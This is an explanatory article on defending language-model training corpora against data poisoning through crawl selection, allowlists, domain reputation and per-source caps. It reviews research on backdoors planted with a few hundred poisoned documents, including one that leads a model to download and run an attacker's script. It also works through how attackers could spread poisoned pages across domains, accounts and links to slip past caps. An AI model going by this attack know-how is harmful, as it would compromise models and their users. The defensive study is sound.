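# Source allowlists, domain reputation and per-source caps in building training corpora

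## Why the origin of training text matters for poisoning

A large language model learns to produce text by predicting the next word across a very large collection of documents, called its training corpus. Builders take most of the text for pretraining, the first and longest stage of this learning, from the public web, where anyone can publish. Someone who wants to change how a future model behaves can therefore publish documents written for that purpose and wait for a builder to collect them, which is called data poisoning. A builder can defend against it by screening the text for signs of tampering. A builder can also control which sources to collect from, how far to trust each one and how much text each may supply. A source is whatever unit the builder applies these rules to, usually a website but sometimes an account, a code repository or a group of sites under one owner.

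### From web page to corpus

Suppose a hobbyist publishes a post about repairing bicycles. The post can start to make its way into a training corpus when a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it reaches, requests its address. Many builders leave this step to Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the archive accounts for 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, a large open corpus, and for all of those in two others, FineWeb and DCLM. If the crawler never visits the hobbyist's site, or the site turns crawlers away, the post cannot get into the corpus, whatever its content.

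The crawler saves a page's HTML, and an extraction tool then strips out menus and other boilerplate to leave plain text. Readers' comments under a post can survive this step, as 71.9% did when Graf and colleagues simulated planted comments in archived pages. Extraction can also separate the text from its web address, and a builder who does not store the two together cannot later apply a rule about origin.

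Filtering removes most of what is left. In the same simulation, pages with planted comments went through the filters of Dolma 3, and about 5.5% passed all three stages. The first stage applied a blocklist of web addresses and simple rules on document length, word length, the ratio of symbols to words, and repetition, and 28.8% of the pages passed. Of those, 40.4% passed the language filters, which keep a page if a classifier gives English a probability above 0.65 and the text contains at least two very common English words. Another classifier then scored the writing for quality against a threshold that varies with the topic, and 47.1% of the remaining pages passed. Of all these filters, only the address blocklist depends on who published the page.

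Deduplication, the removal of repeated documents, made no difference to survival in this test, and an attacker can mostly evade it anyway by varying the wording. The builder then decides how much of the surviving text to use. Origin can matter one last time at this stage, if the builder limits how many documents each site may contribute.

### Poisoning and the four source controls

A poisoned document is one that somebody wrote or altered so that training on it changes the model in a way they want. The change can be general, such as favoring one manufacturer's products no matter who asks, but researchers more often study backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular string of characters, and then it does what the attacker planned. Ordinary testing tends to miss backdoors because the tester does not know the trigger.

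Poisoned documents can look ordinary. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, wrote theirs as changelogs, forum answers and notes attached to code changes. Each mentioned in passing, as if describing a routine setup, that a certain kind of folder path calls for a certain command. That command downloads and runs a script the attacker controls. A filter that looks for odd formatting or rare strings would find very little to flag in these documents.

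The quality filters that researchers have tried do not help much against poisoning, because they respond to a document's form, which an attacker can get right. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected the output of Poison Fountain, a service that feeds deliberately faulty text and code to AI crawlers. They found invented facts, misused programming interfaces or broken logic in 66.5% of the code samples. Yet 93.6% of the code passed a public curation pipeline, compared with 95.0% of real source code. They also tested pages from tarpits, tools that trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated text. Putting a full stop at the end of each paragraph raised the share that survived curation from 16.4% to 91.9%.

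That is the case for judging the supplier instead of the text. Builders have four ways to do it:

- **Crawl selection.** The builder chooses which sites the crawler visits and how many pages it takes from each.
- **Lists.** A blocklist excludes named sources and admits everything else; an allowlist admits named sources and excludes everything else.
- **Reputation signals.** The builder uses measurable facts about a source, such as its age or the links pointing to it, to decide how far to trust it.
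- **Per-source caps.** The builder sets an upper limit on the documents or tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) that one source may contribute to the finished corpus.

Source allowlists, domain reputation and per-source caps don't require anyone to recognise a poisoned document, which is their main advantage when the document reads like any other. Their errors come instead from judging a document by its source. An honest website looks suspicious if it is only a week old, and a comment planted on a respected newspaper's site is trusted because the newspaper is.

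### How much poison an attack needs

How useful per-source caps are depends on how much text an attacker needs to get into the corpus. Early work measured this as a share of the corpus. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of roughly 600 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They tried four attacks: making the model produce gibberish after a trigger, reveal its instructions, comply with harmful requests, or shift its stated preferences or facts. They then gave the models the usual further training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant. Every attack except the one on harmful requests still had a measurable effect, and the gibberish attack worked even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.

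A tenth of a percent of a trillion-token corpus is a billion tokens of attacker's text. If poisoning depends on the attacker's share of the corpus, larger corpora are safer because the attacker has to supply more text. The experiment could not test this because every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens. A share of 0.001% was always a million tokens, so the effect of share could not be separated from the effect of token count.

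Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) varied the number of poisoned documents and the size of the corpus separately in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The corpora therefore ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. They repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

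The backdoor was designed to make the model produce gibberish when it encountered a short trigger. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred randomly chosen tokens. To measure success, the researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is improbable, and they took an increase of more than 50 as a sign that the text was visibly damaged.

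The backdoor attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the corpus for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest models were trained on over twenty times more clean text than the smallest, but this did not protect them. Across model sizes, the backdoor appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came between them.

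Two further sets of experiments point the same way. Souly and colleagues took Pythia, an open model of 6.9 billion parameters, resumed its training partway through, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%, and success still followed the number of poisoned examples. (When they packed the poison tightly into the same training steps, the model needed somewhat more of it.) They also poisoned fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining, on another open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. There they fitted a curve to the attack's success rate, with *n* the total number of training examples and *β* the number of poisoned ones:

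success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

On this curve, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate by between three and four. The researchers warn that the curve's form depends heavily on which mathematical operations they allowed in the search, so the curve is better evidence of a weak dependence than of an exact law.

The result has limits. A backdoor that produces gibberish is about the simplest kind, and 13 billion parameters is small compared with the leading models. Further clean training also weakened the backdoors. When the researchers ran a small simulated alignment exercise on the poisoned Pythia model, the German backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. They did not show that an attack could survive a realistic version of the training that commercial models go through.

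Hu and colleagues went on to test that. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, trained them on clean data to act as command-line assistants, and checked whether they would issue the attacker's download command. With 0.1% poison and an ordinary folder path as the trigger, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. With a rare string as the trigger, the figure was 10.5%. They then kept the rare string but cut the poison to 2,500 documents, still ten times the number in the gibberish experiment. In a single training run, the command appeared on only 1.4% of prompts. So a backdoor can survive clean training, but a harder behaviour seems to need far more than 250 documents to work reliably. Because the corpus size was again fixed, the experiment can't show whether success depends on the number of poisoned documents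 or their share of the corpus.

The evidence on that point is better for fine-tuning. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained 161 versions of a tool-using model in *SilentCall* and again found that poisoning depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data, though it did not succeed with fewer than 750.

The count rule probably does not cover every kind of damage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how corrupted text degrades a model's general performance on clean text, without a trigger. The relative increase in perplexity followed a power law, Δ ≈ C·ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share. Adding clean text lowers ε, so it does help against an attacker who only wants to make the model worse.

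Planted opinions may be another exception. Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to prefer one company over a rival. They kept the poisoned share constant while the corpus grew with the model, so the amount of poison grew twentyfold, yet the shift in preference before fine-tuning stayed roughly the same. If only the count mattered, the shift should have been stronger in the bigger models, unless the effect had already reached its ceiling in the small ones, which the experiment does not rule out.

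### What follows for the builder

For backdoors, at least, builders should consider the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the corpus. Expanding a corpus of 260 billion tokens tenfold with clean text would reduce the share of 250 poisoned documents to 0.000016%, but if the count rule holds at that scale, the attack would work as before. In practice the risk is a little higher, because a larger crawl reaches more sites where an attacker can publish.

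Limits stated as a share can mislead for the same reason. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, a rule that no site may supply more than 0.01% of the tokens still allows 26 million from each site. That is room for about 15,000 poisoned documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used, or some sixty times what their attack required. With a limit of ten documents per source, the attacker would need 25 sources to place the required 250 documents, and the cost of the attack would depend on the price of obtaining those sources.

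A sensible limit on each source would cover tokens as well as documents. Anthropic points out in its account of the 250-document study that an attacker who was sure of getting one page into the corpus could make that page longer. Keeping a source below 250 documents is also not necessarily safe, because 250 is the smallest number that worked in one experiment with one easy backdoor, and the next lower number tried was 100.

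### The attacker

Source controls are meant to stop an outsider with money and time, who controls some sources but no part of the pipeline. This attacker can register domains, open accounts, post on other people's sites and generate text in bulk. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues cite an estimate that about $60 worth of expired domains would once have been enough to poison 0.01% of either of two large image datasets. The attacker can also run publicly released filters on a draft and rewrite it until it passes, as Graf and colleagues assume in their threat model.

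The outsider cannot see which pages the crawler will take, edit the corpus after collection or interfere with later training. An employee who can alter the finished corpus is a separate threat, which rules about websites cannot stop.

If a fraction *p* of planted documents reaches the corpus, an attacker who wants *n* of them there must plant about *n*/*p* on the web. In the pretraining experiments on backdoors, researchers put the poison straight into the corpus, so their figure of 250 documents corresponds to *n*. Every source control is meant to lower *p* or make each document harder to plant.

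People outside the laboratories are already trying to poison training data. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl from three web addresses where opponents of AI run tarpits or poisoning services, and one tarpit page had entered FineWeb. Users had disclosed the addresses on Reddit, so a corpus builder who looked for them could have blocked all three.

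## Deciding what counts as one source

The cost to an attacker of adding sources depends on what the builder counts as one source. If the builder counts each web address, extra sources are free, because anyone who runs a site can create as many addresses as they like. If the builder counts registered domains, the attacker has to pay for each one. The same choice determines how much it costs to escape a blocklist or a bad reputation by starting again as a new source, and which honest writers have to share a per-source cap.

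| Unit | What a new one costs an attacker | What it wrongly lumps together |
|---|---|---|
| Web address (URL) | Nothing | Everyone who posts on the same page |
| Host | Nothing, on a free platform or under a domain the attacker already owns | Users whose pages sit in different folders of one site |
| Registrable domain | A yearly fee | All the users of a platform |
| Owner | The effort of making sites look unrelated | Independent publications that belong to one company |
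| Account | Usually an email address, sometimes a phone number | People who share a login, or a user and whoever stole the password |
| Code repository | Nothing, once the attacker has an account | All the contributors to a shared project |

Web addresses are nearly useless as a unit for counting sources. *Common Crawl* (Nagel, 2023), a set of slides on how the archive collects its data, notes that a single sitemap, the file in which a site lists its pages for crawlers, can point to as many as 2.5 billion addresses. Hosts are hardly better against a domain owner, who can add subdomains at will. In 2017 the crawler found a group of spam sites with 2.5 billion subdomains.

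For most of the web, it makes little difference whether a builder counts hosts or registrable domains. A typical crawl at the time of Nagel's slides fetched pages from 45 million hosts on 35 million domains, or about 1.3 hosts per domain. The two counts differ much more on platforms that give every user a subdomain, where an attacker can also publish for free.

### From host to registrable domain

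A program cannot tell from a host name alone which part of it someone registered. In shop.example.com it is the last two labels (the pieces between the dots), but in shop.example.co.uk it is the last three. Each registry, the organisation that runs an ending such as .uk, sets its own rules, and the Public Suffix List records them because no algorithm can recover them. Mozilla started the list to help web browsers stop one site from reading another's cookies, and volunteers now maintain it.

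Each line of the list is a rule that names an ending under which people can register names, called a public suffix. Hodges (2014), in *publicsuffix.org/list/#specification (aka list format, definitions, algorithm)*, reproduces the matching procedure, which runs as follows:

1. Compare the host with every rule, label by label, starting from the right. An asterisk in a rule matches any label.
2. Of the rules that match, take the one with the most labels. If none matches, treat the last label of the host as the suffix.
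3. Add one more label to the left of the suffix. The result is the registrable domain.

The host blog.example.co.uk matches the rules `uk` and `co.uk`. The second is longer, so the suffix is co.uk and the registrable domain is example.co.uk.

A rule that begins with an exclamation mark is an exception and overrides all the others. In Hodges's sample, `*.tokyo.jp` makes every name directly under tokyo.jp a suffix, and `!metro.tokyo.jp` exempts one of them. The program drops the exception's leftmost label to get the suffix, tokyo.jp, so metro.tokyo.jp is a registrable domain.

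The list has two sections. The ICANN section, named for the organization that coordinates the internet's naming system, covers the endings that registries run, such as com and co.uk (Hoffman, 2020, *The Public Suffix List*). The private section covers ordinary domains whose owners give subdomains to other people. Hoffman gives the example of Tumblr, which creates a subdomain for every user.

The private section of the Public Suffix List is not a complete register of platforms, because domain owners have to ask to be included. Requests are open to those who issue subdomains to "mutually-untrusting parties". An older copy of the list contains blogspot.com, github.io, many domains from a service that points free subdomains at people's home computers, and the domain of a single family.

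### One blog platform or five million sources

When both the ICANN and private sections of the Public Suffix List are used, the longest rule matching joe.blogspot.com is `blogspot.com`. The registrable domain is therefore joe.blogspot.com, and every blog on the platform is a separate source. With the ICANN section alone, the longest match is `com` and the whole platform is one source. According to Nagel's slides, Common Crawl's link data from mid-2021 contained 5,176,495 subdomains of blogspot.com and 5,913,686 of wordpress.com.

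Common Crawl takes the second course. Answering Stegrell (2023), in *Mixture of questions*, Nagel wrote that the crawler maps each host to the name one level below the registry suffix. According to the documentation of *Class EffectiveTldFinder*, crawler-commons, a Java library for building crawlers, includes the private section unless the programmer sets a flag to leave it out. The JavaScript tool tldts, which splits up web addresses, leaves it out by default. As a result, two corpus builders can both report a cap "per domain" while their limits for the same platform differ by a factor of five million.

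Suppose an attacker opens 30 free blogs on such a platform and posts ten poisoned documents on each, and the builder caps every source at ten. If the builder counts each host as a source, all 300 documents can get in, more than the 250 that were enough in the gibberish experiment. If the builder counts registrable domains using only the ICANN section, the whole platform is one source and at most ten documents get in. The attacker would then need 30 registered domains to place all 300. At an assumed $10 a year each, that would cost $300, an obstacle to a prankster but to few others. If the builder also uses the private section and the platform is listed there, each blog is a separate source and all 300 documents can get in.

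The stricter count would exclude almost all honest bloggers, because ten documents for the whole of blogspot.com leave room for fewer than one blog in 500,000. A builder can soften this by setting one limit for each blog and a larger one for the platform. If each of the 5.2 million blogs offers ten documents and the builder picks 100,000 of them at random, each document has about one chance in 518 of being selected. The attacker's 300 documents would then put an average of 0.6 into the corpus. To get an average of 250 into the corpus, the attacker would have to plant about 130,000 documents on 13,000 blogs. This protection depends on random selection. If the builder picks the documents that score highest on a quality filter, an attacker who writes for the filter will get many more documents in.

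The count also depends on the date of the list, which usually changes a few times a week, according to the Public Suffix List. *History of the Public Suffix List* recounts that blogspot.com joined the list, dropped out for two years, and then returned. More recently, the maintainers removed its country versions, such as blogspot.de. With both sections of the list switched on, a program treats each blog under blogspot.de as its own source if its copy is old, but treats them all as one source if its copy is new. Old copies are common. For example, Go's *publicsuffix* package, which supplies the list to Go programs, went from August 2023 to March 2025 without an update. To reproduce a builder's counts, an auditor needs to know which version and which sections of the list the builder used.

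A more direct way to exploit the private section is to get one's own domain onto it. Every subdomain then counts as a new source, at no further cost, for any builder who uses that section. The maintainers make this harder by requiring applicants to prove that they control the domain and to give a reason for the entry. But control of a domain is no evidence of good intentions, and people already apply for the wrong reasons. The Public Suffix List carries a notice against using it to get around the limits that Cloudflare, a large web infrastructure company, places on subdomains.

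### Sybil identities

Douceur named the general problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which is about networks where strangers' computers store data for one another. Such a network might keep copies of a file on several machines so that no single machine can destroy it, but this fails if one person runs all of those machines under different names. Douceur called forging multiple identities a Sybil attack. A per-source cap is also vulnerable to this attack because it limits each identity but not the number of identities.

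One response is to require proof that each identity has its own resources, for instance by having it solve a computational puzzle. Douceur showed that this limits the damage but doesn't prevent it, because an attacker with *ρ* times the resources of the weakest participant the system wants to admit can present *ρ* identities. For domains the resource is money. If a hobbyist can afford the fee for one domain, someone with a thousand times the hobbyist's budget can afford it for a thousand.

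The test also has to check all identities at once, or the attacker can reuse the same resources to pass it repeatedly. Phone checks on new accounts have this weakness if a number that verified one account can verify another the next day. Domain fees avoid it because each name needs its own payment.

Letting accepted identities vouch for new ones does not help much either. If a system admits anyone with *q* vouchers, an attacker who has obtained *q* identities can use them to admit as many more as they like. A link from one website to another is this kind of voucher, so a set of sites that link to each other may still have a single owner.

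Douceur concluded that a large system cannot rule out Sybil attacks in practice unless a central authority vouches that each identity belongs to a different party. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* adds that such an authority would in practice have to check people by hand or in person and detect lost and stolen identities. Web publishing has no such authority. The domain name system ensures that each name has only one holder, but it doesn't limit how many names a holder can have. If a builder counts each registrable domain as one source, anyone can add a source for the low price of registering a domain.

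Douceur also warned that seemingly unrelated changes can undermine a system that takes its identities from elsewhere. The removal of the Blogspot entries is a good example. The maintainers were tidying a list used mainly by browsers, and in doing so they changed the number of sources in other people's corpora.

### Grouping domains by owner

A builder can try to identify which domains belong to the same party and apply a single cap to them as a group. Several kinds of evidence help, but each leads to its own mistakes.

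Registration records often don't show who owns a domain, because many registrants use a privacy service, and thousands of unrelated customers then appear under that service's details. Name servers, the machines that translate a domain into a network address, are a weak clue to shared ownership because a large provider runs them for millions of customers. A shared network address is also a weak clue, because cheap hosting companies put many sites on one machine. A shared analytics code, the account number that a site embeds to measure its traffic, is much more specific, but a web design agency may use one code for all its clients, and an attacker can leave the code out or copy someone else's.

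Unlike registration data, page templates and text are always visible, but unrelated sites can easily share them innocently. Half a million sites may use the same free theme, and newspapers print the same agency story word for word. An attacker can also avoid matching text by having a language model rewrite each copy. Links are another clue. Nagel describes starting from a few known members of a spam cluster and finding the rest by looking for a group of sites that can all reach one another through links. Honest sites also link to each other, so this works best when it starts from sites already known to be bad.

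It makes sense to weight each clue by its rarity. Two sites that share an analytics code with only five others probably have some connection, while sharing a hosting company that has a million customers is almost no evidence of one. Chains of evidence need particular care. If site A shares a server with B, and B shares a template with C, a program that joins every matching pair will group A with C even though they have nothing in common. On a large crawl, this can attribute thousands of unrelated sites to one owner.

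Weak evidence that two sites belong to the same source can be enough to cap them together but not to block them together. If two good sites wrongly share a cap, the corpus loses some of their documents. Blocking a whole group because of one bad member, however, entirely removes any good site that was grouped with it by mistake.

The Pravda network is one operation spread over many domains. Its sites mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Russian social media channels, in many languages. In February 2024 VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, described 193 of these sites, which it had connected partly through shared technical features. Under a cap of ten documents per domain, 193 domains could supply 1,930 documents, almost eight times the 250 in the gibberish experiment, while a cap of ten per owner would limit them to ten in total.

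The network's influence on language models is disputed. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Later that year, in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, Alyukov and colleagues reported testing four chatbots and finding disinformation in only 5% of answers and references to such sites in 8%. They argued that chatbots fall back on these sites when little else has been written about a subject. Chatbots can search the web as they answer, so neither result shows that the network's text was in a training corpus. The case provides good evidence that a publisher will run hundreds of domains, but much weaker evidence that doing so changes a model through its training data.

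### Contributor accounts

On some sites, even a single domain is far too large to count as one source. According to the Public Suffix List, network firewalls use it to reject a rule that would admit everything under github.io while accepting the same rule for github.com. Subdomains of github.io belong to users of GitHub, the code-hosting service, while those of github.com belong to the company. This distinction suits a firewall but can mislead a corpus builder, because users also publish on github.com, where their repositories share one host and differ only in the URL path. A cap on github.com would treat millions of programmers as one source, and exempting the site from the cap would mean trusting all of them.

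On sites where many people contribute, the natural unit is the account, but how to identify it varies by site. A GitHub repository's address includes the account that owns it, but other people may have written much of the code. Git, which records the changes, lets contributors enter any name and email address as the author of a change, so those fields don't prove who wrote it. On a forum page, the builder has to split the text into posts before extraction removes the usernames. Wiki articles are harder because a saved page shows only the current wording, not who wrote each sentence. The builder needs the revision history to find that out, and a crawler may never have collected it.

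Counting by account matters for the attack on command-line assistants described earlier, because its poisoned documents were written as forum answers and notes on code changes. Under a cap of ten documents per account, someone who posts 250 answers from one account gets ten of them into the corpus. Someone who spreads them evenly across 25 accounts gets all 250 in, and on many sites opening that many accounts takes an afternoon. The builder can make this harder by taking documents only from accounts that are several years old, or whose earlier contributions other users have accepted. This shuts out honest newcomers, and an attacker can still wait for new accounts to age or buy established ones.

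## Choosing where the crawler goes: seeds, ranks and page budgets

A crawler can fetch only a small part of the web, so its operator has to choose which sites it visits and how many pages it takes from each. Nagel, Common Crawl's main crawl engineer, estimates that the pages in one monthly crawl link to more than 25 billion different addresses, while the crawler fetches about 3 billion. A builder who starts from Common Crawl inherits these choices, so a planted document reaches the other source controls only if the crawler fetches it.

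### From PageRank to harmonic centrality

Between 2008 and 2012, Common Crawl chose pages by PageRank, the measure Google built its search engine on. PageRank scores a page by the links pointing to it, and a link counts for more if it comes from a page with a high score.

In 2013 Common Crawl began to rely on rankings and other data donated by Blekko, a search engine startup, covering 140 million websites and 22 billion pages. Common Crawl hoped this would keep out spam, pornography and pages written mainly to do well in search results. The crawler then only had to fetch addresses from the donated list. Crawl operators call such starting addresses seeds. Blekko's donations ended in 2015. Later donations were occasional and contained at most 400 million addresses, too few to keep the crawler supplied.

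Since 2017 Common Crawl has ranked domains itself, using a link-based measure called harmonic centrality. Baack of the Mozilla Foundation, who interviewed Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer, reports in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (2024) that the process is now almost entirely automatic. An auditor needs the date of every crawl in a corpus, because Common Crawl chose pages on a search company's recommendation in 2014 but was using links by 2020.

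### How the crawler picks its pages

Nagel has explained the current procedure in his slides and in an answer to Thrush (2022), in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*. It runs as follows:

1. **Build the link graph.** Common Crawl combines the links found in three monthly crawls into a map of which domains link to which.
2. **Rank the domains.** It ranks every domain in the graph by harmonic centrality and uses the ranks to steer the next three crawls.
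3. **Set the limits.** Each domain and host gets a maximum number of addresses, which depends on its rank. This is its crawl budget.
4. **Collect addresses.** About 4 billion come from links in the previous crawl and another 4 billion from 20 million sitemaps. A quick one-day crawl, starting from the home pages of 40 million sites, adds 1.5 billion fresh links. The choice is partly random and partly based on rank, and addresses that have not turned up for 13 months drop out.
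5. **Score each page.** A page inherits a share of its domain's score. The crawler adds a little for every day since it last fetched the page, and more if the address is new. It subtracts a little for every day since it last came across the address, and a penalty if the page was missing last time.
6. **Make the cut.** The crawler drops pages below a threshold, sorts the rest by score within each domain and host, and skips everything beyond the limit.

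The limits for 2022 were as follows:

| Limit | Top domains | Domains below rank 64 million, or never seen before |
|---|---|---|
| URLs per domain | 35 million | 1,000 |
| URLs per host | 150,000 | 800 |
| Subdomains | 500,000 | 6 |

Between these extremes, the limits follow a logarithmic scale. If the URL limit falls in a straight line against rank on a log-log plot, a domain ranked one millionth would get about 11,000 URLs. Only very large platforms could use the full 35 million, since that takes at least 234 hosts with 150,000 URLs each.

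The figures may have changed slightly since then. In October 2024, Nagel replied to Allison (2024) in *URL seeds?* that the approach was still the same apart from minor changes to weights and thresholds. Common Crawl still says it prioritises addresses by harmonic centrality, with about three billion pages in each crawl.

For poisoning, the lowest page limit matters most, because a domain the crawler has never seen may supply 1,000 pages, four times the 250 documents that were enough in the gibberish experiment. The attacker can list every planted page in a sitemap, and the scoring rule favours new addresses. The main obstacle is the score threshold, because pages on a domain with no links start with a very low score. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is for an attacker to raise a domain's harmonic centrality.

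### Calculating harmonic centrality

A domain has high harmonic centrality if many other domains can reach it by following only a few links. Boldi and Vigna (2013), in *Axioms for Centrality*, define the score of a domain *x* as

H(*x*) = Σ 1/d(*y*, *x*)

The sum runs over every other domain *y*, and d(*y*, *x*) is the number of links on the shortest path from *y* to *x*. A domain that links directly to *x* adds 1, a domain two links away adds 1/2, and a domain with no path to *x* adds nothing.

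Suppose three blogs each link to a newspaper, and the newspaper links to a shop. The newspaper scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The shop gets 1 from the newspaper and 1/2 from each blog, for a total of 2.5. The blogs score 0 because no site links to them.

Only paths towards a domain count, so a site can't raise its own score by linking to popular sites. Common Crawl's *Web Graph Statistics Gets a Proper Upgrade* (2026) correctly describes the measure as how easily others can reach the domain. Burns (2026), a member of Common Crawl's staff, reverses the direction in *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data for AI Ranking*, describing a high-scoring domain as one that can reach many others.

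### Link farms and central links

Common Crawl claims on its *cc webgraph statistics* page that harmonic centrality is harder to game than PageRank. It can still be gamed, because any new link to a domain raises the domain's score, a property that *Properties and Expressivity of Linear Geometric Centralities* (2025) calls score monotonicity. The two measures should therefore be compared by how much an attacker can gain for a given effort.

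An attacker can get links by building a link farm, a group of domains that exist only to link to a domain they want to promote. If nobody links to the farm, each of its domains adds 1 to the target's score. In the example above, three such domains would give the attacker's domain the same score as the newspaper.

On the real web, 1 is a tiny amount. Burns reports that each release of Common Crawl's graph covers between 94 and 163 million domains. Suppose 100 million domains can reach some central domain, 1 million directly, 59 million in two links and 40 million in three. The central domain's score, in millions, is then 1 + 59/2 + 40/3, or about 43.8. If it links to the attacker's domain, the same 100 million domains can reach the attacker's domain with one more link, which gives it a score of 1/2 + 59/3 + 40/4, or about 30.2.

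| What links to the attacker's domain | Score it produces |
|---|---|
| A farm of 100 domains that nobody links to | 100 |
| The central domain | About 30.2 million |
| An obscure domain that the central domain links to | About 23.1 million |

The attacker would have to register about 30 million domains for a farm to give the same score as the one central link. At the $10 per domain per year assumed earlier, that would cost $300 million a year.

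Farms do much better under PageRank. In its usual form, every domain gets a base score of 15% of the average and shares 85% of its total score equally among the domains it links to. A hundred farm domains that link only to the target pass on 100 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 12.75 times the average score, which lifts the target from the bottom of the ranking to well above the average domain.

The limited published evidence supports this. In *Centrality measures and thermodynamic formalism for complex networks* (2007), adding a farm of 100 pages to a web graph raised a page from about 200,000th by PageRank to 29,173rd. The paper did not test harmonic centrality. *BUbiNG* (2016), which describes a research crawler, compares the top ten hosts under different measures in three large crawls. Most of PageRank's top results were spam or service sites, while harmonic centrality picked out sites of real interest.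 The difference was smaller but still clear when the researchers grouped hosts by domain, as Common Crawl does. This is only indirect evidence about poisoning, because a poisoner's domain would rank far below the top ten.

Common Crawl's claim therefore holds for farms of isolated domains, but it is much weaker against an attacker who can get one genuine link. PageRank divides a site's score among all the sites it links to, so a link from a directory with a million entries adds very little. Harmonic centrality does not divide the score, so a link from that directory counts as much as one from a site that links to only five others.

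A single link can also raise the scores of a whole link farm. If the central domain links to the attacker's main domain, and that domain links to 100 others, each of the 100 scores about 23.1 million. Millions of ordinary sites are also two or three links from the centre, so the 100 domains would look like ordinary sites but wouldn't reach the top. The crawler ignores links marked "nofollow", a mark many sites put on links in comments, so some of the easiest ways to get a link wouldn't help the attacker.

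Burns already advises people who promote websites for a living that one link from the web's core could raise a site's harmonic centrality more than dozens from isolated sites. He also describes a free tool, made by a search consultant, that shows how the ranks of about 18 million domains have changed since 2023. An attacker can use it to check whether a new link has raised a site's rank. A good rank also tends to last. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, compared Common Crawl's host rankings over periods of up to 15 months and found rank correlations between 0.85 and 0.92, where 1 means an identical order.

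### The spam cluster of October 2017

Harmonic centrality did not keep spam out in its first year. In October 2017 the crawler ran into a cluster of linked spam sites and fetched 56 million pages, about 1.5% of that month's crawl, from 70,000 of the cluster's domains. Links pointed to 320,000 domains in total, with the 2.5 billion subdomains mentioned earlier. Each new subdomain took extra time because the crawler had to look up its network address and fetch its robots.txt, the file that specifies which pages crawlers may visit.

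Common Crawl responded by limiting how many subdomains it crawls on each domain and by trying to detect and block the worst clusters. The subdomain limit saves the crawler a lot of work but does less to keep spam pages out. Under the 2022 limits, 70,000 unknown domains could still supply a total of 70 million URLs, more than the crawler took in 2017.

To detect spam clusters, Nagel looks for domains with a poor rank and a suspiciously large number of subdomains or outgoing links. One version of the rule multiplies a domain's rank by its number of known subdomains. In data from 2021, 6suqmv2.site had the highest product, 33.6 trillion, with 993,576 subdomains and a rank of about 33.8 million. Blogspot.com had five times as many subdomains but ranked 24th, so its product was only 124 million.

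This rule works well on clusters that branch into huge numbers of subdomains, but it would miss a poisoner who spreads 250 documents over 25 domains with one host each. Even at rank 34 million, each of those domains would have a product of only 34 million, well below Blogspot's. Automatic detection is also unreliable for domain parks, networks of interlinked junk pages in which a crawler can get stuck. Baack reports that Common Crawl's staff watch for them and intervene manually. That makes sense for a problem that can take up most of a crawl, but the staff would not notice a few hundred ordinary-looking pages that way.

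### Other ways to set a page budget

Nagel's slides credit the idea of a budget for each domain to IRLbot, a research crawler that Hsin-Tsang Lee and colleagues presented in 2008. IRLbot based a domain's budget on how many other registered domains linked to it. Under this rule, a link from a central domain counts no more than any other, so buying one good link no longer works. But link farms become effective again, because an attacker can add a link by registering another domain. A hundred farm domains count as a hundred links, which is more than most honest small sites have. Boldi and Vigna list ease of spamming among the obvious shortcomings of such counts.

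A crawler can also rank pages by how useful their text will be for training, rather than by their links. Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025) simulated this in *Craw4LLM* on 900 million English pages. Their crawler started from 10,000 random seeds, fetched the pages they linked to, and scored each with a public classifier that corpus builders use to filter training data. It then kept the 10,000 best, followed their links, and repeated this until it had 20 million pages. This works because high-scoring pages tend to link to other high-scoring pages.

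Yu and colleagues then trained a small 411-million-parameter model on the pages from each method and compared the results with a model trained on pages drawn from the best tenth of the whole collection. Their crawler's pages gave 95.3% of that model's performance, compared with 78.1% for pages chosen at random and 69.5% for pages chosen by number of incoming links. They estimate that a crawler guided by incoming links would have to collect almost five times as many pages to do as well.

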